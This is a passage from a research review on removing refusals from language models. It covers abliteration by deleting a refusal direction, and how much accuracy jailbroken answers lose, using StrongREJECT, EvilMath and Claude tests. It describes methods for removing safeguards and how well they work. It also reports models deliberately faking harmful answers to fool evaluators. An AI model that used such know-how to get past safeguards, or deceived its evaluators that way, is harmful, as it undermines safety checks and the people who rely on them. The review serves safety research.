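| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

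On the first three tests, seven scores rose and eight fell, none by more than 1.5 points, which is roughly what chance alone would produce. But all five models scored lower on TruthfulQA, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that its questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss. A less cautious model may accept a popular myth that it used to reject, even if it has lost no knowledge.

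In these results, abliteration appeared to do almost no damage, but the tests could miss some kinds. Arditi and colleagues followed the practice of a public leaderboard and presented the questions without the chat format in which people use these models, so the tests would miss any harm specific to chat. None of the models wrote long chains of reasoning, either. Arditi and colleagues used several measures of coherence because they considered each one flawed in some way.

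### How a useful feature can shrink

Researchers who study the insides of language models widely think that models represent many concepts as directions. Suppose a model uses some direction f, also of length 1, to keep track of something it needs for a maths problem. Let c be the cosine of the angle between f and r, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. After the removal of r, the length of what is left of f is

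√(1 − c²)

| Cosine between the feature and r | Length left after removal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.5% |
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 44% |

Two directions picked at random in a 4,096-dimensional space are usually nearly at right angles. Their cosine is typically about 0.016, so removing one shortens the other by about 0.01%. An ability unrelated to refusal should therefore be almost unaffected, which fits the 2024 results. Removing r is more likely to damage features that overlap with it.

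These percentages illustrate the geometry and do not predict benchmark scores. A model may still use a feature well at 80% of its original length, and later layers may compensate. Another model may fail at 95% because its answer depended on a small margin. If a model represents a distinction only along r, it loses that distinction completely.

Some overlap is likely because of how researchers find r. Harmful and harmless prompts usually differ in topic and style as well as in harm, and all of these differences go into the averages. Young's review of this work, *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), explains that r also carries part of the average activation on harmless prompts. It cites a study by Petrov in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones yielded no working refusal direction. Deleting r may therefore also delete some information about a question's subject.

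Newer methods try to clean r of such material first, or delete several directions at once. Deleting more directions can cost more. If they are all at right angles to one another, the remaining length is

√(1 − c₁² − c₂² − … − cₖ²)

Six directions that each have a cosine of 0.3 with a useful feature would leave 68% of it, compared with 95% for one.

### School maths under three tools

Young's earlier study, from December 2025, compared several abliteration tools on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. He measured changes in ability on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each edited with three tools. One tool automatically tries many versions of the edit to find one that leaves few refusals and has little effect on answers to harmless prompts. The other two make the edit in a single pass. The table shows the GSM8K scores.

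| Model | Original | Automatic search | First single-pass tool | Second single-pass tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 44.6% | 40.1% | 43.6% | 44.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.5% | 48.4% | 47.6% | 48.3% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 70.9% | 52.1% | 72.4% | 70.5% |

Yi-1.5-9B had both the largest loss (18.8 points) and the largest gain (1.5 points). Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so chance could easily explain the gain but not the loss. The same nine edits changed scores by at most 1.6 points on MMLU and HellaSwag, where the model chooses between short answers, so checking only those two tests would have missed most of the damage to Yi-1.5-9B.

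Young suggests that refusal and mathematical reasoning may share parts of the model, but the two single-pass tools barely changed the same model's maths performance. Either the search tool damaged something it did not need to change, or the other tools removed less of the refusal. We can't tell which from Young's results, because he reports remaining refusals only for the search tool, which left Yi-1.5-9B refusing 25 of 100 harmful prompts. He also edited each model only once with each tool, so another run might give a smaller loss.

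### Reasoning models

The original finding came from models that start answering immediately, so whether they refuse has to be settled before the first word. In a reasoning model, it can be settled during the chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the same edit works on four open reasoning models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. They computed one refusal direction from activations at the end of the prompt and another from activations during the reasoning. The two directions were generally not very similar, so a single direction probably does not capture everything that leads these models to refuse.

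Removing the refusal direction taken from the reasoning cut refusals on 487 test prompts from 93.4% to 3.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 60.0% to 7.5% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers then tested all four models on AIME 2025 (competition maths), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and BBEH Mini (difficult reasoning puzzles). Ten of the 12 scores fell, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. AIME has only 30 problems, so individual results on it are imprecise, but the overall decline is hard to attribute to chance.

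This loss is much larger than anything a model could gain on such tests by refusing less, because models have little reason to refuse competition maths. The losses are similar to those of the Qwen3-8B version that Zhao and Dong modified by an undisclosed method.

Deleting the refusal direction may harm long reasoning more than short answers, because small errors accumulate. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps, all of which must be right. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it solves about 90% of the problems (0.999¹⁰⁰). If the edit lowers the accuracy of each step to 99.8%, it solves about 82%. A test with one-step answers would show a drop of only 0.1 percentage points. Models can correct their own mistakes, so the actual effect may be smaller.

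Some edited models also left answers unfinished. When the deleted direction was taken from the end of the prompt, GPT-OSS-20B left 39.9% of its answers to a set of harmful prompts incomplete, compared with 2.4% before, because its reasoning looped or turned into gibberish. But the benchmark losses came from deleting the other direction, which left at most 4.1% of those answers incomplete in any model. Unless unfinished answers were much more common on the benchmarks, most of the loss must come from wrong answers.

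### Removing more refusals from a military model

The amount of damage also depends on how thoroughly the edit removes refusals. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) measured this by applying increasingly strong edits to a military version of gpt-oss-20b, the open model that Yamaguchi and colleagues tested. They work at EdgeRunner AI, a company that builds language models for soldiers. US Army veterans wrote 221 realistic questions that a model might refuse, and the unedited model answered only 3.0% of them.

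The table gives results for some of the edits. The changes are relative, so a fall from 50% to 49% counts as −2%.

| Version | Veterans' questions answered | Military tests, average change | General tests, average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | n/a | n/a |
| Light edit | 29.6% | +0.3% | −0.8% |
| Main reported edit | 69.5% | −2.0% | −2.3% |
| Stronger | 79.6% | −4.8% | −3.0% |
| Much stronger | 93.1% | −14.3% | −5.6% |
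| Strongest | 82.7% | −34.2% | −10.3% |

FitzGerald and colleagues conclude that editing a model can bring its answer rate up to that of the best general-purpose models while reducing its performance by 1% to 4%, but that removing refusals almost completely reduces performance far more. Beyond a certain point, stronger editing made the model answer fewer of the veterans' questions and do worse on the tests.

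Averages hide large differences between tests. The version that answered 79.6% of the questions lost 16.2% on a test named after the C-130 transport aircraft and nothing on one about combat medicine. The main reported version lost only 3.6% on the C-130 test. No military expert had reviewed the C-130 questions, so a large change there deserves less weight than one on the tests that veterans wrote or checked.

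Among the general tests, TruthfulQA scores fell most, by 13.0% in the main version. Arditi and colleagues also found a drop on all five of their models. School maths scores didn't fall measurably at any editing strength, although maths was the most sensitive ability in Young's 2025 comparison. The test may have been too easy for a larger reasoning model. The researchers also read questions that the original model got right and a heavily edited version got wrong. The edited version's reasoning was as long as the original's but more often mistaken, unlike the endless loops that Yamaguchi and colleagues saw.

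Whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how many of a soldier's questions resemble the veterans'. Assuming that the original model refuses only questions like these, that it is equally accurate on these and other questions, and that the average loss on the military tests applies to both, the main edit increases the number of correct answers once their share exceeds about 3%. The version that answers 93.1% of the veterans' questions does better than the main edit only if that share exceeds about half. For most users, removing the last few refusals would therefore lose more correct answers than it gained.

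FitzGerald and colleagues argue that the long-term solution is to train military models without refusals from the start. Their own company would benefit from that conclusion, and they didn't test it in this study. A trade-off between removing refusals and preserving ability is plausible, since the average loss on military tests grows fairly steadily with the strength of the edit.

### Why a small divergence is weak evidence

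People who publish edited models often report how little the edit changed the model's answers to harmless prompts. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the original model gives each possible next token t a probability P(t) and the edited one gives it Q(t), the divergence is

D = Σ P(t) × log (P(t) / Q(t))

The divergence is zero when the two models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions move further apart. Young's 2025 study treats values below 0.1 as excellent preservation, but measured losses do not follow the divergence closely.

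| Edited model | Divergence | Change in ability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 0.04 | School maths down 4.5 points |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.25 | School maths down 18.8 points |
| Mistral-7B | 0.32 | School maths down 0.2 points |
| Military gpt-oss-20b, very light edit | 0.10 | General tests down 0.3% on average |
| Gemma 3 12B, public release | 0.10 | General tests down 12.3% on average |

The last two rows can be compared directly because FitzGerald and colleagues ran the same tests on both models. The very light edit had the same divergence as the Gemma release but removed almost no refusals. The Gemma release answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, but lost 27.8% of its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, 18.2% on school maths and only 1.2% on easy science questions.

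One reason for the mismatch is that the usual measure covers only the first token of each answer. For a whole answer of n tokens, the divergence is a sum,

D(answer) = D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ

where each later term is an average over the text that the original model might have written up to that point. If every token contributes only 0.01, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a total divergence of 10, but the first-token measure records 0.01. The first token of a maths solution may be a word like "To" or "First", which tells an editor almost nothing about the calculation that follows.

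The choice of prompts also matters because the harmless prompts are mostly everyday instructions, and a model can respond to those exactly as before while making more mistakes in graduate-level science. An automatic search may make this worse if it selects the edit with the lowest divergence on certain prompts, since that criterion does not penalize damage that appears only on other prompts.

Young's 2026 study tested first-token divergence more directly. He edited ten models from five pairs of older and newer releases, and kept only edits with a divergence of at most 0.1. He concludes that this threshold did not limit how much ability the models lost.

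Deleting the refusal direction can change a model a great deal and still leave many of its refusals in place. Across eight models in Young's 2025 comparison, those with the largest divergence from the original model also tended to refuse the most afterwards (r = 0.87). Qwen2.5-7B had a divergence of 1.65 and still refused 42 of 100 harmful prompts, while Zephyr-7B, at 0.08, refused two.

### Counting refusals in an edited model

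The other common measure, counting stock refusal phrases, becomes less reliable after an edit because the edited model may warn that something is illegal and then explain it anyway. In Young's 2025 study, a phrase search classified 72.2% of 900 answers to harmful prompts as non-refusals, while a classifier trained on Arena answers classified 95.7% that way. Most of the disagreements involved answers with disclaimers.

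His 2026 study repeated the comparison on 42 edited models, using a language model called WildGuard as the judge. In the first 100 tokens of each answer, the phrase search and the judge found nearly the same number of refusals on average. For individual models, though, their refusal rates differed by an average of 7 percentage points, and either method could give the higher rate. When the phrase search covered the full answers, its refusal rate was 8.4 percentage points higher than the judge's.

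Young also calculated Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement. It fell from 0.73 on the original models to 0.40 on the edited ones in the main part of the study. Part of that fall may come from the statistic itself, which tends to be low when nearly all answers belong to one category. Two language-model judges still agreed with each other at 0.82.

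FitzGerald and colleagues first tried to detect refusals using only a language model as a judge, but it often labelled complete answers as refusals because their violent content triggered its own safety training. They therefore searched for refusal phrases first and used the judge only on answers that contained one.

The results of an edit also vary between models and between attempts. In Young's 2026 study, one method left an older OLMo model refusing 3.6% of 972 harmful prompts and its successor refusing 65.0%. Newer models are not always harder to edit, since the older and newer Mistral models hardly differed under the same method (6.9% and 4.0%). Young's edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused 40.4% of the prompts, while a public version built with the same default settings refused 26.4%. An "abliterated" label is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular model will refuse.

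### When a model complies but does no better

A model that refuses less often may still fail the tasks it attempts. Young cites an experiment in which removing a single direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. The model may have failed most of the tasks it newly attempted, or it may have earned most of its score on tasks it had never refused. Counting correct answers on the previously refused tasks would distinguish between these explanations.

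Another study Young cites tested edited coding models on requests to insert security flaws into programs. The models agreed, but their size limited how often they succeeded. Young also describes a defense that lets someone remove a model's refusals but makes the model answer most hazardous requests with false information. Such a model would have a very low refusal rate, and only someone able to check its answers would notice that they were wrong.

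Quality also varied among the reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues edited. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it refused and how specific and convincing it was. On 24 prompts that all four original models had refused, the models edited using a direction derived from their reasoning averaged between 0.50 and 0.89. The 0.50 average may include refusals and unfinished answers as well as vague ones, so it doesn't show the quality of a typical answer.

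### Stock market decisions

Many people use models for decisions that, unlike these benchmark questions, have no correct answer. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested whether abliteration changes such decisions. He gave models the same reports and debate transcripts about 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange and asked whether each share would rise or fall in the following weeks. The models were the original Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3-30B and an abliterated version of each, both from the same outside publisher. He used 18 weeks of data and asked each model every question five times, which produced 21,600 predictions in total.

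The original models never refused this task, so any consistent difference between the original and edited versions must be a side effect of the edit or of the edited model's packaging. Fafuła checked the packaging closely and found that the edited Gemma came with an outdated prompt template that garbled its instructions. He discarded that version's first results and reran it with the original template.

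| Change after abliteration | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that a share would rise | +12.2 points | +7.4 points |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | −0.008 | +0.109 |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | 3.7 → 2.7 | 3.5 → 1.3 |
| Length of self-criticism | +4.0 words | +7.4 words |

Both edited models became more optimistic, and the uncertainty ranges for both changes exclude zero. Gemma's average confidence hardly changed, but the share of its predictions with a stated confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Qwen became clearly more confident. The share of Qwen's predictions with a one-week horizon fell from 95% to about 55%, while nearly all of Gemma's had a one-week horizon both before and after the edit.

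The models' stated confidence was a poor guide to how consistent their predictions were. When Fafuła repeated a question, every version gave the same prediction more than 90% of the time. The edited Gemma expressed less confidence than the original but was just as consistent.

The edit didn't improve the predictions, and no version did better than buying the shares and holding them. In weeks when the index of large companies rose, the edited Gemma gained 0.57% on those companies and the original lost 0.04%. In weeks when the index fell, the edited version lost 0.61% and the original gained 0.05%. A model that leans towards predicting rises makes money in a rising market even if it can't tell which shares will rise.

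The same thing can happen to a benchmark score. Suppose shares rise in a share p of cases, and a model with no skill predicts a rise in a share u of cases. Its expected accuracy is

p × u + (1 − p) × (1 − u)

If shares rise half the time, accuracy is 50% whatever the value of u, so a 12-point shift towards optimism would not change the score. If they rise two thirds of the time, the same shift raises accuracy by about four points, and the edited model looks better when it has only become more optimistic.

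A loss of general ability is unlikely to explain these changes. All four versions produced correctly formatted answers every time, and Qwen followed the detailed instructions equally well before and after the edit. Gemma followed them slightly less well after the edit. When asked what event would change its answer, it named a concrete price or level in 85% of cases, down from 95%.

The cause is less certain. If the refusal direction partly represents danger, as Arditi and colleagues allow, a model without it might give less weight to risks and use fewer hedging words. That would fit the optimism, but it doesn't explain why only one of the models became more confident. Fafuła compared each original model only with its abliterated version. An edit of similar size but unrelated to refusal might have shifted the predictions just as much. Testing such an edit would show whether the refusal direction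 is responsible.

Fafuła's study is a self-published draft that covers two models and one kind of decision. He registered three predictions in advance, and only the one about optimism came out as expected. The differences in words expressing doubt depend on a word list that he set after collecting the data. The optimism result is more reliable because it appeared in both models and among large and medium-sized companies.

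## How jailbreaks lower the accuracy of the answers they obtain

A jailbreak changes only the prompt, so it can't damage a model the way retraining or abliteration can, but the answer it obtains may still be much worse than the model could have given. This was easy to miss because researchers often counted an attack as successful whenever the model stopped refusing.

### Answers that few people can check

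Few people know enough about explosives or pathogens to judge a jailbroken model's answers about them. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that human raters would need considerable expertise, and that a language model acting as judge may lack it too. There is also usually no unrestricted version of the same model for comparison, so a poor answer could mean that the jailbreak made it worse or that the model could not have answered well anyway.

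Counting non-refusals avoids these difficulties, but it measures how often a model answers rather than how good the answers are. One research team reported a 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that translated requests into a language with few speakers. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce this result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* and got mostly vacuous or incoherent answers.

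Automated judges have improved since then, but they still make mistakes. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six of them with human labels, and ran five on an uncensored model so that they were less likely to refuse to judge the answers. One dataset contained 330 answers from GPT-4o mini, none of them an explicit refusal. Human labelers counted only 73 (22%) as successful jailbreaks, whereas a search for refusal phrases would have counted nearly all of them.

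A judge that asks a language model for a single verdict agreed with the human labels on 85.5% of the 330 answers. Its error rates imply that it called about 85 answers successful and that human labelers agreed with only about 55 of those verdicts. The most accurate judge, which splits each request into parts and scores the answer to each part, wrongly passed 3.9% of the failed answers. But a labeler without the relevant expertise can accept a convincing answer that is wrong.

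### StrongREJECT

Souly and colleagues designed their benchmark, StrongREJECT, to measure how useful a jailbroken answer is as well as whether the model gave one. It has 313 forbidden prompts, chosen so that a person with internet access could write a good answer within an hour. A language model judges whether each response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is. With both ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the score is

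score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

The StrongREJECT formula has the same form as the score identity for benchmarks, with a quality rating in place of accuracy. To check the scoring, five people rated 1,361 answers. Compared with their ratings, a search for refusal phrases overstated the harmfulness of an answer by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale, and the StrongREJECT formula overstated it by 0.01.

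Most of the 37 jailbreaks tested scored poorly under this formula. Against GPT-4o, only six averaged above 0.3. An attacker who tried them all and kept the highest-rated answer to each prompt would have averaged 0.95, though this selection also favors answers that the judge overrated.

A low score could still mean that the model often refused. To isolate the effect on answer quality, Souly and colleagues tested the same jailbreaks where there were no refusals to overcome. They applied them to the forbidden prompts on Dolphin, an uncensored model, and to 171 harmless MMLU questions on GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that got the fewest refusals from ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers. The first version of *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* reports a similar test on GPT-4, in which most of the jailbreaks lowered MMLU accuracy even when only valid responses were counted.

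The link between fewer refusals and worse answers comes partly from how refusals were measured. Souly and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases, and a model that receives a garbled prompt may reply with nonsense that contains none of those phrases. The same garbling would lower both the measured refusal rate and the quality of the answers. The fall in accuracy doesn't depend on that link, but 171 questions are too few to measure it precisely. At an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about three points.

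Neither test involves a model answering a checkable question that it would otherwise have refused. The Dolphin test also depends on a language model to judge whether an answer is convincing.

### School maths as a forbidden subject

Nikolić and colleagues made models refuse questions with known answers. They used 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K, competition problems from the MATH dataset, and 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions from WMDP. The original models answer these questions without refusing, so their accuracy provides the missing baseline for jailbroken answers.

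The researchers made the models refuse in three ways. In some runs they used a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, to tell the model not to help with the subject. In others they fine-tuned the model on questions paired with refusals. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they relied on Anthropic's harmlessness training. To trigger refusals, they had GPT-4o reword school maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, with the numbers and logic unchanged, and called the reworded set EvilMath.

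| Source of the refusals | Model | Maths problems refused |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% |
| System prompt | Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6% |
| System prompt | Llama 3.1 405B | 78.3% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | 95.1% |
| Fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 70B | 95.5% |
| Harmful wording | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92.8% |

Rewording a problem can make it harder even without a jailbreak, because GPT-4o might drop a detail or the strange story might confuse the target model. Nikolić and colleagues therefore reworded each EvilMath problem again, replacing the harmful objects with unusual but harmless ones such as unicorns, potions and gemstones. They kept an EvilMath problem only if the target model solved its unicorn version.

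This filter was clearly necessary, because without it the accuracy lost to rewording would have looked like an effect of the jailbreak. Llama 3.1 405B solved 95.1% of the original school problems but only 52.0% of the unicorn versions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku solved 56.5% of the unicorn versions. These figures presumably describe the set before filtering, since a model should solve nearly all the problems that remain afterward.

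The filter may make the loss look slightly larger than it is, though. A model that solves a problem once may fail it on a second attempt, so its accuracy on problems selected this way tends to fall a little even without a jailbreak.

### The formula

Nikolić and colleagues define the jailbreak tax as

tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy of jailbroken answers) / baseline accuracy

The accuracy of jailbroken answers is measured only on the questions where the attack succeeded. Under the formal definition, an attack succeeds whenever the model gives any response other than a refusal. The description of the maths tests seems to require a correct answer as well, but then every successful answer would be correct by definition, and there would be no loss of accuracy to measure.

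Llama 3.1 70B solves 93.9% of the school maths problems when nothing makes it refuse them. After an attack with a jailbreak tax (the share of the original accuracy lost) of 91%, the model still answers, but its accuracy falls to 93.9% × (1 − 0.91), or about 8.5%.

Because the tax leaves out failed attempts, it doesn't show how many correct answers an attacker gets. If the attack succeeds on a share s of the questions, the share of all questions answered correctly is

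s × (1 − tax) × baseline accuracy

On the same baseline, an attack that succeeds 40% of the time with a 5% tax gets correct answers to about 36% of the questions, while one that succeeds 99% of the time with a 91% tax gets correct answers to about 8%. Ranking the attacks by success rate alone would put the second far ahead.

The formula also makes losses on different tests hard to compare. WMDP questions have four options, so a model that guesses gets 25% right. If a jailbreak reduced Llama 3.1 70B to guessing, its accuracy would fall from a baseline of 79.2% to 25%, a tax of only 68%. On school maths, where guessing rarely works, the tax can approach 100%.

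Accuracy measured only on answered questions also depends on which questions the model answers. An attack that mostly gets answers to easy questions will appear to reduce accuracy less than it does.

### Eight attacks

The study tested eight attacks, including fine-tuning, which changes the weights and so isn't a jailbreak in the narrower sense. The table gives the main results for Llama 3.1 70B when a system prompt caused the refusals.

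| Type of attack | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A contrary instruction in the system prompt | No loss on biology or school maths |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | Little loss |
| Many example exchanges in the prompt (many-shot prompting) | Little loss |
| Automatically optimized text (two attacks) | Much smaller loss for one of them than for the branching search below, on school maths |
| Translation into another language | More than 40% lost on the hardest competition maths |
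| Repeated rewriting by a second language model | 91% lost on school maths, more than 80% on the hardest competition maths |
| Rewriting with a branching search | More than 40% lost on the hardest competition maths, and more on school maths |

Attacks that got past refusals about equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, and Nikolić and colleagues found no clear correlation across attacks between success rate and loss of accuracy. Many-shot prompting preserved accuracy but succeeded on fewer than 20% of the biology questions. Its accuracy there was therefore measured on fewer than 200 answers, and the model may have found those questions easier than the rest.

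On Claude 3.5 Haiku, both rewriting attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. The 26% figure is probably the best estimate for a commercial model of that period, because the model's refusals came from its own training. The much larger loss of 91% in the study's results, or 92% in its abstract, came from the worst attack on a model whose refusals came from an added instruction.

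Most attacks lowered accuracy by about the same amount in models ranging from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, although *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports smaller losses in more capable recent models. On biology questions at 405 billion parameters, the attacks that succeeded most often also tended to lower accuracy the most.

The tax was not consistently higher on harder problems either. Both rewriting attacks had their highest tax on school maths, the easiest maths test in the study. To see what this suggests about how the answers go wrong, suppose an attack completely spoils the answers to a share g of the questions and leaves the rest unaffected. Accuracy then falls to (1 − g) × baseline, so the tax is g whether the test is easy or hard.

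Now suppose that the attack makes every step of the reasoning slightly less reliable, as deleting the refusal direction may do. If the chance of getting a step right falls from q to q′, and a solution needs n steps, the tax is

1 − (q′ / q)ⁿ

If a jailbreak lowered the model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 97%, the jailbreak tax (the relative loss in accuracy) would be 6% on a three-step problem and 26% on a 15-step one. The measured tax does not rise with difficulty, which suggests that these attacks mostly make the model fail whole questions rather than make more errors at each step, perhaps because the model no longer receives the right question.

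### Ruling out the refusal training

Training a model to refuse maths questions might have made it worse at maths. Part of the accuracy loss attributed to jailbreaks (the "jailbreak tax") would then come from the refusal training (an "alignment tax"), and no jailbreak could recover the lost ability.

The simplest attack, a contrary instruction in the system prompt, restored the original accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B on both biology and maths. This is strong evidence that the model still had the ability while it was refusing, and that the much lower accuracy under other attacks comes from those attacks. One attack that restores full accuracy is enough for this argument, even if it is crude or unrealistic.

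The evidence is a little weaker for models fine-tuned to refuse. The simplest attack on these models was to fine-tune them again on questions with correct answers, which also preserved most of their accuracy. This second round could have retaught some maths or biology as well as removing the refusals. Evidence from many-shot prompting has a similar weakness, since worked examples often help a model and could hide some loss of accuracy.

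Nikolić and colleagues also tested the models on subjects they were still supposed to answer questions about. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to refuse maths changed its score on MMLU humanities and social science questions from 83.6% to 84.6%. Fine-tuning it to refuse biology changed its score on the easiest competition maths from 88.5% to 87.0%. The researchers found no significant differences, and the versions that refused because of a system prompt scored slightly higher than the original on both tests.

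### Altered, crowded and translated questions

An attack that rewrites the prompt may change the question. School maths problems are very sensitive to this because one missing number makes the right answer unreachable. Nikolić and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to change only the context around the question, but language models don't always follow such instructions.

Altered questions would also explain an apparent disagreement with StrongREJECT, where the rewriting attack with the 91% loss of accuracy was among the most effective that Souly and colleagues tested. Their prompts are detailed questions, but a reworded request for information can still get a relevant answer, and their formula scores how specific and convincing an answer is without checking it against an answer key. The same attack could therefore do well on StrongREJECT and very badly on maths.

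Changes to the question probably don't account for the whole drop in accuracy. The same small OpenAI model did the rewriting for Llama and for Claude, yet Claude's accuracy fell by at most 26%. Claude may have needed fewer rewrites before it answered, which would have left its problems closer to the originals. It may also have been better at finding the question inside a confusing prompt.

The text that a jailbreak adds around a question may itself make the answer less accurate. Many jailbreaks bury the question under long or irrelevant material, or put it in an unusual encoding. Souly and colleagues thought that encodings in particular made answers worse. In one example from Nikolić and colleagues, a model solved a harmless problem about two workers' pay but failed the harmful version after many-shot prompting with 100 examples. Its detailed solution divided the shipments wrongly between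 pay rates and gave a difference of 7 kilograms instead of 20. The question contained the numbers the model needed, so the mistake was in the reasoning.

Translation can lose details too, and models are often weaker in languages with little training text. Nikolić and colleagues used Chinese, Serbian and Swahili to cover a range from plentiful training text to very little. A researcher could measure the part of the tax due to language alone by giving the original model the same translated questions when it had no reason to refuse them.

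The same comparison works for any attack. The total loss in percentage points is

(baseline − original model under attack) + (original model under attack − refusing model under attack)

Suppose the original model solves 94% of the problems normally and 60% under attack, while the refusing model solves 50% under the same attack. Then 34 of the 44 lost points come from the attack's changes to the prompt, and only 10 depend on the model treating the subject as forbidden. The StrongREJECT tests on Dolphin and GPT-4o measured the first kind of loss, since neither model had a refusal to overcome. They show that jailbreaks can lower answer quality just by changing the prompt.

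### Wrong answers on purpose

The second kind of loss could arise if a model recognizes a harmful request and answers it wrongly on purpose. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) call this strategic dishonesty in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*. In one of their examples, QwQ-32B responded to a request about dangerous chemicals with a convincing list that included nonexistent substances. A harmful-looking answer with deliberate errors is safe in practice, but a judge that reads only the text may record it as a successful jailbreak.

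Researchers gave more than 80 models an explicit choice between refusing a harmful request, complying with it and faking an answer, with an example of each option. Many models often faked answers. In Google's Gemini family, newer and larger models did so more, while GPT-5 and Kimi-K2 almost never did. The differences between models followed no clear pattern. Grok 3 was mostly honest, but Grok 3 mini and Grok 4 were not, and faking did not correlate reliably with general capability (r = 0.21, p = 0.18).

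Because this experiment listed faking as an option, it doesn't show how often models fake when a user simply tries a jailbreak. There is some evidence that models fake without being offered the choice. Panfilov and colleagues cite earlier work in which Claude 3 Opus sometimes pretended to accept a request and then gave unhelpful information. But such reports are anecdotal and don't give a rate to compare with a jailbreak tax.

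In a second experiment, researchers instructed models to write answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate flaws. These answers fooled all eight automated judges tested, including StrongREJECT's scoring method run on GPT-5-mini, and more capable models wrote more convincing fakes. The StrongREJECT formula is a better measure than a count of refusals, but it can't detect that an expert-sounding answer is wrong when the judge lacks the relevant knowledge.

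Panfilov, Nikolić and colleagues used the maths problems to check whether such errors were deliberate. They took problems that a model could solve in the unicorn version, then gave it the harmful version with an instruction to sabotage harmful requests. A wrong answer was therefore probably deliberate. To detect such answers, they used a probe on the model's activations, trained on other statements in which a model presented the same fact honestly or dishonestly.

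The probe worked much better on large models. On a scale from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, it scored 96 for QwQ-32B, 73 for Qwen3-32B and 14 for Qwen3-8B. When the researchers shifted QwQ-32B's activations along the direction the probe found, the share of wrong answers fell to 5% or rose to 96%, depending on which way they shifted them. The model could evidently still solve most of the problems it was getting wrong.

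They also ran an optimization attack on Qwen3-32B while a system prompt told it to fake harmful answers. Refusals disappeared and an automated judge scored the answers as harmful, but the probe marked 96% of them as deceptive. An attack could therefore have a success rate near 100% while obtaining very little true information.

Deliberate errors are therefore possible, and a low accuracy score looks the same whether the model was confused or dishonest. But deliberate errors seem less likely to explain most of the jailbreak tax on maths. Panfilov and colleagues fine-tuned QwQ-32B to give wrong answers to harmful maths problems, and it still often treated EvilMath as ordinary maths and solved it correctly. The 91% loss came from ordinary school problems that a system prompt had forbidden, and these gave Llama little obvious reason to lie. Deliberate errors are more plausible for Claude 3.5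 Haiku, which refused 92.8% of its EvilMath problems and so apparently regarded them as harmful. Anthropic could run a probe on Claude's wrong answers, but outside researchers can't, because they have no access to its activations.

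## Whether jailbreaks still lower accuracy in more capable models

Nikolić and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 3.1 and found that the largest model lost about as much accuracy to most jailbreaks as the smallest. But *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, published in May 2026, reports that the most capable Claude models lost far less accuracy than the weakest. Daniel Zhu, Zihan Wang, Xuchan Bao and Jerry Wei, who wrote the paper, all work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

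### Twenty-eight jailbreaks on Claude

Zhu and colleagues took 28 jailbreaks from Anthropic's bug bounty program (which pays outsiders to report weaknesses), from expert testers at the British and American government AI safety institutes, and from published research. Nineteen encode the question, so the model has to decode it before answering. The other nine mostly leave the question readable and surround it with other text, such as a role-play.

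They tried these on Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, using five sets of multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology. They ran Opus 4.6 twice, the second time at maximum thinking effort, which lets the model reason longer before answering.

The baseline is the same model's accuracy on the same questions with no jailbreak. The researchers asked for the answer in ten different ways, both with and without a jailbreak, and kept the best score in each condition, because an attacker would look for the wording that works best. No way of asking was best in more than about a fifth of cases.

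| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under the jailbreaks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
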